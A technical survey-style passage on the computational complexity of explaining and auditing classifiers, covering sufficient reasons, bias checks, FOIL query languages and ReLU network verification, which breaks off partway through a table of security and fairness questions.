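No such ranking works for a decision tree, because how much it helps to keep one feature can depend on which others are kept. Barceló and colleagues prove NP-hardness by a reduction from the *dominating set* problem for directed graphs without cycles. A set of vertices is dominating if every vertex outside it has an incoming arrow from a vertex inside it, and the problem is to decide whether some dominating set has at most k vertices.

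The reduction numbers the vertices so that every arrow goes from a lower number to a higher one, and creates one feature for each vertex. The tree tests the features from the highest number down until one is 0. It then tests the features of the vertices with arrows into that feature's vertex, and accepts if at least one of them is 1. If no feature is 0, the tree accepts. No path tests a feature twice, because the arrows come from lower-numbered vertices, whose features the tree has not yet tested.

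In the graph with arrows 1→2, 1→3 and 3→4, the set {1, 3} is dominating, and (1, ⊥, 1, ⊥) is a sufficient reason for accepting 1111. Vertex 1 alone is not dominating because it has no arrow to 4, and (1, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥) is likewise not a sufficient reason because the tree rejects 1100.

The same argument works for any such graph. If a set is dominating, the first 0 the tree reaches is at a vertex outside the set, and that vertex has an arrow from a vertex in the set, so the tree accepts. If a set is not dominating, some vertex outside it has no arrow from any vertex in the set. The tree rejects the completion that sets that vertex and every vertex with an arrow into it to 0, and all other vertices to 1. The sufficient reasons for 11…1 are therefore exactly the dominating sets.

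For networks, the problem has both difficulties, because there are many candidate reasons and checking even one is co-NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues reduce from a problem that Christopher Umans proved Σ₂ᵖ-complete: given an OR of ANDs, decide whether at most k literals from the last AND are enough to make the whole formula true.

The direct translation gives the wrong answer for the formula c ∨ (a ∧ b) with k = 1. The correct answer is no, because neither a nor b is enough alone. But a sufficient reason has to explain a full instance, which also gives c a value. For the instance 111, c = 1 is a sufficient reason with one feature, so the translation gives yes.

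The reduction therefore makes k + 1 copies of the formula, each with its own copies of the variables that are missing from the last AND:

(c₁ ∨ (a ∧ b)) ∧ (c₂ ∨ (a ∧ b)).

Now c₁ = 1 is not enough, because the second half can still be false. In general, a reason with at most k features leaves out all the extra variables of at least one copy, so it has to make that copy true using only literals from the last AND, as the original problem requires.

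### Counting accepted completions

Counting takes one backward pass over an FBDD, but for perceptrons it is as hard as counting the solutions of a subset-sum problem. The bank's scorecard accepts 15 of the 32 possible applicants with the cut-off at 92 and 14 with it at 93, so exactly one possible applicant scores 92. A fast method for counting accepted applicants would therefore solve any subset-sum problem with two counts and a subtraction. Barceló and colleagues use this subtraction to prove that counting is #P-hard for perceptrons, by way of the *knapsack* problem of counting the subsets whose sum stays within a limit.

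Approximate counting avoids the problem, because a difference of one applicant among billions falls within a small relative error. Deterministic algorithms for knapsack counting get within any chosen percentage of the true count in time polynomial in the size of the perceptron and the required precision. For ReLU networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this, even with randomness, unless NP = RP, because even a rough percentage estimate would show whether the network accepts any instance, which is SAT. RP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with errors only on "yes" instances.

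An auditor asking about acceptance rates may not need an exact count. For any model, about 18,500 random completions are enough to estimate the accepted share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, though sampling can't prove that the share is zero. Both exact counting and sampling treat all combinations of the undefined features as equally likely, which they aren't among real applicants.

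### Which model is easier depends on the question

Networks are never easier than the other two models in the table, which agrees with the common view that trees and linear models are more interpretable. But whether diagrams or perceptrons are easier depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for perceptrons but NP-complete even for decision trees, while counting is easy for FBDDs but #P-complete for perceptrons.

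The easy and hard problems swap between perceptrons and decision diagrams because of how the models are built. In a perceptron, each feature contributes to the sum independently of the others, so ranking the features solves problems about the best few. Counting is hard because it depends on exactly which sums are possible. A decision diagram divides the instances into separate paths, so the counts for different paths can be added. A sufficient reason, however, has to work on every path that remains open, and a feature that helps on some may be useless on others.

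For a given question, Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another if the question falls into a lower complexity class for the first. They do not claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. Most definitions refer to human understanding, while theirs depends on the choice of questions and on worst-case inputs. The complexity of a question can differ greatly from how easily a person understands the model or its explanations. A perceptron's smallest sufficient reason is easy to compute even if that reason contains 5,000 features, but it would be of little use to an applicant. A tree with ten nodes is easy to read, even though the general problem for trees is NP-complete.

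### Shallow and deep networks

The hardness results in the table already hold for networks with a few layers, so they can't show that deeper networks are harder to explain. To find a difference, Barceló and colleagues look more closely at the number of flips, k.

An auditor can try every way of flipping at most k features. With 60 features, that means about 36,000 instances for k = 3, but 9 × 10¹⁰ for k = 10. The number is polynomial in the number of features for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. *Parameterized complexity* is the study of whether an algorithm can avoid this growth, so that k affects only a constant factor. Vertex cover has such an algorithm, which takes about 2ᵏ steps times the size of the graph. It picks an edge with neither end chosen, tries choosing each end in turn, and repeats this at most k times. Theorists believe no such algorithm exists for finding k vertices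 that are all connected to one another.

Problems that seem to have no such algorithm fall into a hierarchy of classes. The version used here, the W(Maj) hierarchy, is based on circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The problem that defines level t is to decide whether setting exactly k inputs to 1 can make a circuit output 1, when no path through the circuit has more than t gates with many inputs.

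For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the flipping problem is at least as hard as level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. The problem therefore belongs to level 10 for 6 layers (t = 1) and is at least as hard as level 11 for 36 layers (t = 11). If level 11 is strictly harder than level 10, 36-layer networks are strictly harder to explain in this sense than 6-layer ones.

This conclusion assumes that every level of the hierarchy is strictly harder than the one below, which is unproved. It also covers only networks whose weights have a number of digits at most logarithmic in the number of units. That excludes the two-unit subset-sum network, which is hard because of its large weights. The theorem does not separate 6 layers from 7, or even from 20. It ranks shallow networks below deep ones, but the problem for 6 layers is already hard for level 1.

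### Bias in one decision

Arenas and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected features can reverse it. This happens exactly when the unprotected features are not a sufficient reason for the decision. Checking one decision for bias is therefore easy for FBDDs and perceptrons, but NP-complete for ReLU networks.

Checking one of a network's decisions for bias is hard only when there are many protected features. With two, such as marital status and criminal record, the auditor can run the network on all four combinations and compare the answers. With p protected features, this takes 2ᵖ runs.

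### Bias in the whole model

Checking whether a model makes *any* biased decision is harder, even for a perceptron with one protected feature. Suppose three unprotected features have weights 3, 5 and 9, and the protected feature has weight 1. With threshold 15, the protected feature changes the decision only for applicants who score exactly 14 on the others. An applicant with the features weighted 5 and 9 scores 14, so the model is biased. With threshold 14, the applicant would have to score 13 on the others, and the model is not biased because no combination of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 13.

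Changing the weights 3, 5 and 9 can turn this question into any subset-sum problem, so deciding whether a perceptron is biased is NP-complete. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* proves this in different terms. It calls a set of features a *global* sufficient reason if their values determine the model's answer on every instance. A model is unbiased exactly when its unprotected features form a global sufficient reason, and checking this is co-NP-complete for both perceptrons and neural networks.

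The hard cases are perceptrons in which the protected features have little weight. If the protected features can together shift the sum by at least as much as any one unprotected feature can, then a perceptron that doesn't give everyone the same answer must be biased. This is because, when the unprotected features are changed one at a time from their lowest possible score to their highest, no single step is large enough to jump over the range of scores in which the protected features decide the outcome.

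Decision diagrams can be checked for bias one protected feature at a time. If two applicants differ only in protected features and get different answers, then changing those features one by one to turn the first applicant into the second must change the answer at some step. A model is therefore biased exactly when changing a single protected feature can change an answer. To test a feature, an auditor sets it to 0 in one copy of the diagram and to 1 in another, and checks whether the two copies are equivalent. This check takes polynomial time for OBDDs, and the randomized equivalence test can be used for FBDDs.

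*Local vs. Global Interpretability* states that a deterministic algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time for all FBDDs. But its algorithm compares pairs of leaves as if only one path led to each leaf, which is true of decision trees but not of diagrams with shared nodes. A correct deterministic polynomial-time algorithm would also let us test whether two FBDDs are equivalent in polynomial time without randomness, because we could join the two diagrams under a new start node that tests a protected feature, and the combined model would be biased exactly when the diagrams differ.

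Counting the biased decisions is harder still for FBDDs. SAT reduces to deciding whether any instance passes two FBDDs, one that checks the copies of each variable and one that checks the clauses. If we join these two under a protected feature, the number of biased decisions gives the number of instances on which the diagrams disagree. We can combine this with the number of instances each diagram accepts, which is easy to count, to get the number that pass both. That is the number of satisfying assignments. The paper's claim that a closely related count takes polynomial time for FBDDs therefore also holds only for trees, unless P = NP.

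| Question | Decision tree | FBDD | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this decision biased? | P | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is any decision biased? | P | polynomial with randomness | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| How many decisions are biased, with one protected feature? | P | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

### Explaining the whole model

An auditor might also want the smallest set of features that determines the model's answer on every instance. For decision trees and networks, *Local vs. Global Interpretability* finds that this is easier than explaining a single decision, while for perceptrons it is harder:

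| Smallest sufficient set of features | Decision tree | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| for one instance | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| for every instance | P | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |

One instance can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons. For example, if a model accepts when at least half of its features are 1, every set of half the features is a minimal sufficient reason for the instance 11…1. But the minimal sufficient set for the whole model is unique, so an algorithm can find it by starting with all the features and dropping, in any order, each one that the others make unnecessary. For a network with n features, this takes n calls to a program that proves "for all" statements.

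The paper also classifies questions about single features. A feature is necessary for a decision exactly when flipping it alone changes the answer, so two runs of any model are enough to check. Deciding whether a feature is *relevant*, meaning that at least one minimal sufficient reason contains it, can be much harder. This is NP-complete for FBDDs and perceptrons and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks, but takes polynomial time for decision trees. In a decision tree, each leaf with the opposite answer gives the set of features that would have to change for the instance to reach that leaf. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to one of these sets that contains no smaller one.

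A *smallest* sufficient reason is easy to find for a perceptron, but it can be hard to tell whether a given feature appears in any minimal one, because the answer can depend on whether other weights add up to a particular number. For example, a perceptron has weights 3, 5, 9 and 1, and the instance is 1111. With threshold 15, the features with weights 5, 9 and 1 form a minimal sufficient reason, since they add up to exactly 15. With threshold 14, the feature with weight 1 is irrelevant, because no combination of the other weights adds up to 13.

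### How much can change without changing the answer

A *semifactual* explanation describes changes to an input that would not have altered the model's decision. In *Even-if Explanations*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024) give the example of a hiring model that rejects only applicants who want both part-time work and a salary of at least $5,000 a month. Someone who applied for a full-time, on-site job at a lower salary could be told, "You would have been hired even if you had asked for remote work and a higher salary." A semifactual is more informative when it changes more features.

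Alfano and colleagues prove that finding the largest number of features that can change without affecting the answer takes polynomial time for FBDDs and perceptrons, and is NP-complete for networks. Finding the fewest flips that do change the answer has the same complexity for each model. For binary features, there is a simple way to reduce one problem to the other, although Alfano and colleagues write that they see no natural one.

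To find the largest number of features that can change without changing the model's answer, one can flip all n features of the instance and run the model on this opposite instance. If the answer is the same, all n features can change. Otherwise, the largest number is n minus the fewest flips that turn the opposite instance into one with the original answer. This works because an instance that differs from the opposite one in k features differs from the original in the other n − k.

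On the bank's scorecard, applicant 10110 has 92 points and is accepted. The opposite instance, 01001, has 81 points and is rejected, but adding the 14-point feature gives 11001, which has 95 points and is accepted. The applicant could therefore change the other four features and still get the loan, but losing only the 14-point feature would lead to a rejection.

An applicant may also care which features change. Alfano and colleagues let users state preferences, such as changing their salary rather than their hours. For a restricted class of preferences, the problems they study about the best explanation can still be solved in polynomial time for FBDDs and perceptrons, but are co-NP-complete for neural networks.

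## Queries that alternate "there is" and "for all"

The polynomial-time algorithm for fixed queries over diagrams and perceptrons works only if all the quantifiers are the same kind. Evaluating a fixed query that mixes "there is" and "for all" can be NP-hard even over a small decision tree, and each further alternation can make it harder.

### Acceptances that survive any single change

An auditor may want to find acceptances that do not depend on any single feature. Call an instance *stable* if flipping any one of its features leaves the model's answer unchanged. In the running example, 11100 is accepted but not stable, because changing any of its three 1s to 0 makes the model reject it, while 11110 is both accepted and stable. Arenas and colleagues study the query that is true when a partial instance has an accepted, stable completion. It is true for (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥, 0) and false for (1, ⊥,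 ⊥, 0, 0), whose only accepted completion is 11100.

With x ⊂ y for "x ⊆ y but not equal", the formula takes three steps:

Adj(x, y) = x ⊂ y ∧ ¬∃z (x ⊂ z ∧ z ⊂ y)

Diff(x, y) = Full(x) ∧ Full(y) ∧ ¬(x = y) ∧ ∃z (Adj(z, x) ∧ Adj(z, y))

Stable(x) = ∀y (Diff(x, y) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(y))).

Adj(x, y) holds if y extends x by exactly one feature. Diff(x, y) holds if x and y are full instances that differ in one feature, since z can then leave that feature undefined and keep the rest. The query is

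∃y (x ⊆ y ∧ Pos(y) ∧ Stable(y)).

This query is in NP for all the models considered here, because we can check a proposed y by running the model on y and on the n inputs that differ from y in one bit.

Arenas and colleagues prove NP-hardness over decision trees by reducing from SAT with three literals per clause. The tree has one *selector* feature per clause and one feature per variable. It tests the selectors in order until one is 0, then moves to a small subtree that accepts if the assignment satisfies that selector's clause. If every selector is 1, the tree accepts. For m clauses, the tree has only 4m internal nodes. The partial instance in the query sets every selector to 1 and leaves the variables open.

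The tree accepts every completion of this partial instance, and flipping a variable makes no difference while all the selectors are 1. Flipping a selector to 0 sends the instance to the subtree for that clause. A completion is therefore stable exactly when its assignment satisfies every clause. For (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q), with the features in the order s₁, s₂, p, q:

| Completion | After flipping s₁ | After flipping s₂ | Stable? |
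|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | reject | accept | no |
| 1101 | accept | accept | yes |
| 1110 | accept | accept | yes |
| 1111 | accept | reject | no |

The subtrees can test the variables in a common order, so the tree is also an OBDD, and the query is NP-complete for both classes. It remains NP-complete even if queries are limited to two variable names, because Arenas and colleagues rewrite it with only two.

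The same query is easy for a perceptron, because only the completion with the highest sum needs to be checked. Suppose another completion is accepted and stable, and change one of its open features to the value that gives a higher sum. Flipping that feature back gives the old instance, which the model accepts, and flipping any other feature gives a sum at least as high as the same flip gave before. The new instance is therefore accepted and stable too, and repeating this change leads to the completion with the highest sum. On the bank's scorecard, an applicant with all five features still has 115 points after losing the most valuable one, which is above the cut-off of 92.

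### Adding the completion check to the language

Queries with only "there is" cannot express Full, AllPos or AllNeg, so Arenas and colleagues add these three as basic predicates while still allowing only one kind of quantifier. The version with only "for all" can express sufficient reasons and minimal sufficient reasons.

According to their main theorem about this fragment, all its queries take polynomial time over a class of models exactly when two particular queries do. One of them is

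PartialAllPos(x, y, z) = ∃u (x ⊆ u ∧ AllPos(u) ∧ ∃v (y ⊆ v ∧ u ⊆ v) ∧ ∃w (z ⊆ w ∧ u ⊆ w)).

The partial instance u must extend x and must not conflict with y or z. If y has a 1 and z has a 0 at some feature, u has to leave that feature open. This divides the features into those with given values, those that must stay open and those that are free. The query is true if some choice for the free features makes the model accept every completion. An auditor could use it to check whether some combination of job and housing gets an applicant accepted whatever their marital status and criminal record. The other query, PartialAllNeg, replaces AllPos with AllNeg.

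For a perceptron, one sum is enough to answer PartialAllPos. Each free feature takes its better value and each open feature takes its worse one, and the answer is yes if the sum reaches the threshold. On the bank's scorecard, if only the 58-point feature must stay open, the sum is 115 and the answer is yes. If the 47-point feature must stay open as well, the sum falls to 68 and the answer is no.

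PartialAllPos is NP-complete for decision trees and OBDDs. The proof again uses the selector tree, with the selectors left unset and values chosen for the variables. The tree accepts for every setting of the selectors exactly when the assignment to the variables satisfies every clause.

Arenas and colleagues state the theorem for every class of models, which is too general. One exception is a class of models with two switches. Each model accepts if both switches are on, rejects if both are off, outputs f if only the second is on, and outputs g if only the first is on. The formula f is an AND of clauses with at most two literals each, and g is an AND of Horn clauses, which have at most one unnegated variable each. Formulas of either type are easy to solve, even with "for all" in front of some variables, so PartialAllPos and PartialAllNeg both take polynomial time.

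Another query in the fragment is hard for these models. It asks for two partial instances a and b that satisfy AllPos and have a common extension, where a has the first switch open and the second on, and b has the first on and the second open. Then a guarantees that f is true and b guarantees that g is true, so a common extension gives an assignment that satisfies both. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard, because any formula in conjunctive normal form can be rewritten as a two-literal part and a Horn part. The published proof is wrong because it fills in the partial instances one at a time, which can produce an a that has no common extension with any suitable b.

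The conclusions for the models in this comparison still hold. In a perceptron, the same value of a feature is best for every partial instance that has to satisfy AllPos, so the choices never conflict, and every query in the fragment takes polynomial time. The hardness for trees and OBDDs does not depend on the theorem, and not every query in the fragment is hard for them. For example, checking that a given partial instance with d defined features is a *minimal* sufficient reason takes only d + 1 completion checks, one for the reason itself and one for each feature that might be superfluous.

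### Diagrams of bounded width

Arenas and colleagues prove that every fixed FOIL query, however often its quantifiers alternate, can be evaluated in polynomial time on complete OBDDs whose width stays below a fixed bound. An OBDD is *complete* if every path tests every feature, and its *width* is the largest number of nodes that test the same feature.

A diagram that accepts if the number of 1s is even has width 2 for any number of features, because its nodes only have to distinguish an odd count so far from an even one. A majority rule does not have bounded width. For 101 features, its counting diagram has 51 nodes that test feature 51. The selector tree is also outside the class, since the nodes of a complete version have to distinguish which clause is being checked.

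The proof turns the whole query into one larger diagram. This diagram reads the first feature of every variable in the query, then the second feature of every variable, and so on, and each node has three outgoing edges, for 0, 1 and ⊥. The construction has four parts:

1. For x ⊆ y, the diagram compares the two values at each feature and remembers whether it has found a violation. This takes width 4, because between the two values it has to tell apart a 0, a 1, a ⊥ and an earlier violation.
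2. For Pos(x), it follows the model and remembers whether x has had a ⊥. If the model has width k, this takes width at most 3k.
3. For "and" and "or", it runs two diagrams in parallel, which at most multiplies their widths.
4. For ∃x, it stops reading x and keeps track of the set of all nodes that some choice of x could have reached. A diagram of width w has at most 2ʷ such sets per feature. "For all" is "not there is not".

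(The published proof gives width 3 for the first step, which leaves out the case where x has a ⊥, and has the widths add in the third. Widths can multiply: with enough features, "the number of 1s is divisible by 3" needs width 3, "divisible by 5" needs width 5, and both together need width 15. The theorem needs only a bound that does not depend on the number of features.)

The final width depends on the query and the model's width, so if both are fixed, the work grows linearly with the number of features. But the constant factor can be enormous, because each alternating block of quantifiers can increase the width exponentially. A width of 10 can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, after one block and 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, after two.

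### Hardness at every level of the polynomial hierarchy

Without such a restriction, Arenas and colleagues prove in *EXPLAINER*, every level of the polynomial hierarchy has some fixed FOIL query over decision trees that is hard for that level.

Their reduction starts from formulas such as ∃X₁ ∀X₂ ∃X₃ φ, where each Xᵢ is a block of variables and φ is an AND of three-literal clauses. With three blocks, deciding whether the formula is true is complete for the third level, and the same pattern works for every odd number of blocks. The selector tree for φ accepts under every setting S of the selectors exactly when the assignment satisfies φ. Therefore

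∃X₁ ∀X₂ ∃X₃ φ is true exactly when ∃X₁ ∀X₂ ∃X₃ ∀S (the tree accepts) is true.

The extra block in the tree version doesn't make the problem harder, because the completion check determines in one pass whether the tree accepts for all S. Arenas and colleagues conclude that evaluating queries with k + 1 blocks over a decision tree is complete for level k when k is odd.

The query has to stay the same while the blocks grow, so the blocks go into its parameters. Let bᵢ have a 1 at every feature in Xᵢ and ⊥ elsewhere, and let Same(b, y) mean that b and y define the same features, perhaps with different values. FOIL can express this with ⊆ alone. If s has a single defined feature, then y leaves that feature undefined exactly when s ⊆ y is false but s and y have a common extension. Same(b, y) requires that this holds for b whenever it holds for y, and the other way round. A slightly shortened version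 of the query for three blocks is

∃y₁ (Same(b₁, y₁) ∧ ∀y₂ (Same(b₂, y₂) → ∃y₃ (Same(b₃, y₃) ∧ ∀z ((Full(z) ∧ y₁ ⊆ z ∧ y₂ ⊆ z ∧ y₃ ⊆ z) → Pos(z))))).

Each yᵢ is an assignment to one block, and z adds the selectors. The query has the same length for every φ.

The hardness also holds for OBDDs and FBDDs, because the selector tree can test its features in a fixed order, and for ReLU networks, because every tree has an equivalent network of polynomial size. Every fixed query over these models is in the polynomial hierarchy. A partial instance takes about 2n bits to write down, so a query with k alternating blocks is at level k or below. The PSPACE-hardness of long queries therefore depends on an unbounded number of alternations.

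For perceptrons, Arenas and colleagues (2021) prove that the fixed query BiasedModel is NP-hard, but they do not classify full FOIL further. A version of subset sum with alternating quantifiers shows that perceptrons are no exception. For example, given the weights 3, 5 and 5, the question could be whether there is a choice for the first feature such that, for every choice for the second, some choice for the third makes the total exactly 8. The answer is yes, because the 3 can be included first, and the last 5 can then be included only if the other 5 is not. For a total of 3 the answer is no, because including the first 5 already exceeds that total.

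Such questions can encode any formula ∃X₁ ∀X₂ ∃X₃ φ of the kind above. Each clause has its own decimal digit in the total, and each true literal in the clause adds 1 to that digit. (A negated literal ¬p counts as 1 − p, which gives p the weight −1 in that digit and moves a constant into the target.) Two extra features per clause, chosen last, can each add 1 more. The digit can therefore be exactly 3 if one, two or three literals are true, but not if none are. No digit exceeds 5, so nothing carries, and the total can be 33…3 exactly when the assignment satisfies φ.

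A perceptron only tests whether the total is *at least* some number. The bias query turns this into a test for equality, as in the earlier reduction from subset sum, because a protected feature with weight 1 changes the decision exactly when the total from the other features is one less than the threshold. The fixed query is true if there is a y₁ such that for all y₂ there is a y₃ for which the resulting decision is biased. Evaluating this query is hard for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, and queries with more alternations are hard for each higher level. BiasedModel is the version with a single block of quantifiers.

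Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, these results contradict what Barceló and colleagues suggested in 2020, that a query of constant size needs only a constant number of calls to an NP oracle, a subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. A constant number of calls is enough for a query that combines a fixed number of separate "there is" and "for all" questions. But when the quantifiers are nested, as in ∃y₁ ∀y₂ …, the answer to the inner question depends on y₁, which can have exponentially many values. If a constant number of calls were enough for every fixed query over decision trees, the hierarchy would collapse to Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can solve.

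### When a network is one level harder than a tree

Although fixed queries reach every level for all three kinds of model, an individual query can be harder for a network. The difference comes from the completion check, as four queries show. (Π₂ᵖ contains the problems whose yes and no answers are the reverse of a problem in Σ₂ᵖ.)

| Query | Perceptron | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
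| Does the model accept anyone in group u? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Does u have an accepted, stable completion? | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Can the free features be set so that the model accepts whatever the open ones are? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is y a smallest sufficient reason for x? | P | co-NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

In the third query, an auditor can check in one pass over the tree whether proposed values for the free features work. Over a network, this check is co-NP-complete. To prove hardness for the higher class, we start with any formula ∃p ∀q φ, where p and q are blocks of variables, and build a network for φ from logic gates, with the variables in p as free features and those in q as open ones.

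The stability query has no such gap because checking a proposed completion takes only n + 1 runs of the model, which are fast for a network too. A "for all" that ranges over few instances is quick to check for any model.

Hardness for the last query follows from the hardness of deciding whether an instance has a sufficient reason with at most k features. Arenas and colleagues add k + 1 new features to the tree. If the new features are all 1, the new tree always returns the original tree's output for the instance. Otherwise, it runs the original tree. The extended instance sets the new features to 1, so they form a sufficient reason of size k + 1. This is a smallest one exactly when the original instance has no sufficient reason with at most k features. The same construction works for networks, where the original problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

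More generally, suppose a fixed query has all its quantifiers at the front, in k alternating blocks. Once the outer variables have values, the innermost block is a query with only one kind of quantifier, which can be evaluated in polynomial time over FBDDs and perceptrons. The whole query is therefore at level k − 1 or below for these models, while the general bound for a network is level k.

### Languages that limit alternation

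An auditor with a good SAT solver may not need a polynomial-time algorithm, since the solver can serve as the NP oracle. The practical aim is then a language that can express the usual explanations and whose queries take few oracle calls to evaluate. In *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, Arenas and colleagues start with DT-FOIL, which restricts the range of every quantifier. Its queries take polynomial time to evaluate, but it cannot express minimality. Q-DT-FOIL adds unrestricted quantifiers without alternation and requires a constant number of oracle calls, while Opt-DT-FOIL, for optimization, requires a polynomial number.

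*EXPLAINER*, from July 2026, extends this approach beyond trees. Arenas and colleagues build their language ExplAIner in three layers:

- **The atomic layer** contains all first-order formulas over ⊆ and ≼ (which compares numbers of defined features). Each fixed formula of this kind takes polynomial time.
- **The quantified layer** adds AllPos, AllNeg and unrestricted "there is". "For all" may range only over partial instances with exactly one defined feature.
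- **The top layer** combines formulas from the quantified layer with "and", "or" and "not".

If AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time for a class of models, queries in the quantified layer are in NP. A proof of a "yes" answer lists the partial instances for each "there is". With n features, each "for all" ranges over only 2n cases, so the proof can cover them one by one. The stability query is in this layer because its "for all" ranges only over single features. The query that checks whether y is *not* a smallest sufficient reason for x is also in this layer, and it is NP-complete over decision trees.

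In the top layer, negation turns "there is" into an unrestricted "for all", but no formula may put an unrestricted "for all" inside the scope of an unrestricted "there is". For example, an auditor can ask whether y is a smallest sufficient reason for one applicant but not for another. This query combines a co-NP question with an NP question, and two oracle calls answer it. Fixed combinations of this kind make up the *Boolean hierarchy*, in which higher levels allow more NP questions. Every ExplAIner query belongs to some level, and for every level there is an ExplAIner query that is hard for that level over decision trees.

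These bounds apply when the auditor already has an explanation to check. Finding one can be harder, because the query then starts with an additional "there is". Arenas and colleagues give an ExplAIner formula for which checking a given x over a decision tree takes a fixed number of calls to an NP oracle, but finding a suitable x solves the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem ∃p ∀q α. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can find such an x.

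Opt-FOIL avoids this by allowing only queries for a partial instance that satisfies a formula φ from the quantified layer and is minimal in an order ρ from the atomic layer. When φ means "x is a sufficient reason for this applicant", the order ⊂ gives a minimal sufficient reason and ≺ gives a smallest one. Users can combine conditions to find, for example, a reason that two applicants share. In the running example, 11101 and 11110 share the sufficient reason (1, 1, 1, ⊥, ⊥), while 11100 and 00111 share none. Users can also query for a second explanation that differs from the first, and can use an order that leaves out a feature, such as gender, when comparing explanations.

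The algorithm first asks the oracle whether any solution exists. If so, it builds a solution one feature at a time, asking whether some solution has a 0 there and, if not, whether one has a 1. If both answers are no, the feature stays undefined. The algorithm then asks whether a better solution exists, builds it if so, and repeats until there is none.

This procedure stops after polynomially many rounds. If two partial instances have the same numbers of 0s, 1s and ⊥s, reordering the features turns one into the other. Reordering never changes whether ⊆ or ≼ holds, so if the order ranked one instance above the other, repeating the reordering would give a chain of improvements that returned to its start, which is impossible. Each round therefore reaches a new combination of counts. With 60 features there are 1,891 combinations, and each round takes at most 121 calls, so the total is at most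 about 229,000 calls. For ≺, the number of defined features falls in every round, so about 7,400 calls are enough. An order with its own parameters can need more rounds, but for a fixed order the number is still polynomial. The computation is therefore in FPᴺᴾ, the class of functions computable in polynomial time with an NP oracle.

All of these bounds depend on a polynomial-time completion check. Perceptrons and FBDDs have one, and so do deterministic DNNF circuits, in which no two inputs of an OR can be true at once. For formulas in conjunctive normal form, AllPos takes polynomial time but AllNeg is co-NP-complete, so the bounds still hold for queries that do not use AllNeg. For ReLU networks, neither AllPos nor AllNeg can be checked in polynomial time unless P = NP.

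For networks, every bound moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Queries in the quantified layer are in Σ₂ᵖ, and the search for an Opt-FOIL explanation needs a Σ₂ᵖ oracle instead of an NP oracle. An ordinary SAT solver doesn't solve Σ₂ᵖ problems in a single call, because each proposed explanation must also be checked against all of its completions.

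## Networks with real-valued or rounded arithmetic

A bank's network would normally take income as a number, not as a yes/no feature such as "over 40,000". With real-valued features there are infinitely many possible applicants, so an auditor can't list them all. A computer can still evaluate queries exactly, because a ReLU network can be written as a formula about real numbers.

### A network as a formula of linear arithmetic

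*Linear real arithmetic* is a first-order logic whose variables stand for real numbers. Its formulas may add variables, multiply them by rational constants and compare the results, but they may not multiply one variable by another. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, translates ReLU networks into this logic. If a hidden unit has weighted sum z and output y, its formula is

z = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b ∧ ((z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y = z)).

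Joining the formulas for all units with "and" gives a formula Net(x, y), which is true when y lists the values inside the network on input x. Its size grows linearly with the size of the network.

The quantifiers now range over complete inputs, not partial instances. A group such as "applicants aged 40 to 50 with an income above 30,000" becomes a few linear inequalities. The auditor can ask whether the network accepts anyone in the group, or whether it accepts everyone:

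∃x ∃y (Net(x, y) ∧ Group(x) ∧ Accept(y))

∀x ∀y ((Net(x, y) ∧ Group(x)) → Accept(y)).

Each input determines the values y, so they can join whichever block contains x and need no quantifier block of their own. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, combines this observation with Eduardo Sontag's 1985 theorem that deciding sentences of linear real arithmetic with k alternating blocks is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy. The class is Σₖᵖ if the sentence starts with "there is" and Πₖᵖ if it starts with "for all". A query with k blocks about a ReLU network is therefore at level k or below, the same bound as for binary features. Binary features are a special case, because the formula can include the condition x₁ = 0 ∨ x₁ = 1.

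### Guess the active units, then solve a linear program

For a query with a single "there is" block, the theorem comes down to a method that verification researchers had long used. Call a hidden unit *active* if its weighted sum is positive. The method has four steps:

1. Guess which hidden units are active.
2. Replace each active unit by its weighted sum and each inactive unit by 0, which turns the network into a linear function.
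3. Write down the inequalities that make the guess correct, along with those for the group and the required output.
4. Check whether these inequalities have a common solution. This is a *linear program*, which takes polynomial time to solve.

The query is true if the linear program for at least one guess has a solution. A network with h hidden units has at most 2^h guesses, so a network with two hidden units needs at most four linear programs, however many features it has.

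On binary inputs, by contrast, two hidden units are enough for NP-hardness. The subset-sum network with target 93 rejects all 32 binary inputs. With real inputs, one of its four linear programs requires a weighted sum between 93 and 93½, which fractional features can reach. Requiring each feature to be 0 or 1 would double the number of linear programs for every feature, giving 2ⁿ⁺² for n features.

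In general, verifying a ReLU network with real inputs is NP-complete. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) report in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that several papers had claimed this from 2017 onwards, but that Sälzer and Lange (2021) proved it only later, in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. The hard part was showing that the problem is in NP. A proof of a "yes" answer can't simply list the input, because a real number may have infinitely many digits. It can instead list which units are active, using one bit per unit. This leaves a linear program, and a linear program with a solution always has one whose numbers take polynomially many bits. In their 2022 paper, Sälzer and Lange prove membership in NP directly and extend the result to every piecewise linear activation function.

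### Monotonicity, fairness and planted triggers

Wurm classifies a range of questions about security and fairness by their quantifiers. Some of the results for ReLU networks are:

| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that raising one feature never lowers the output? | for all inputs | co-NP-complete |
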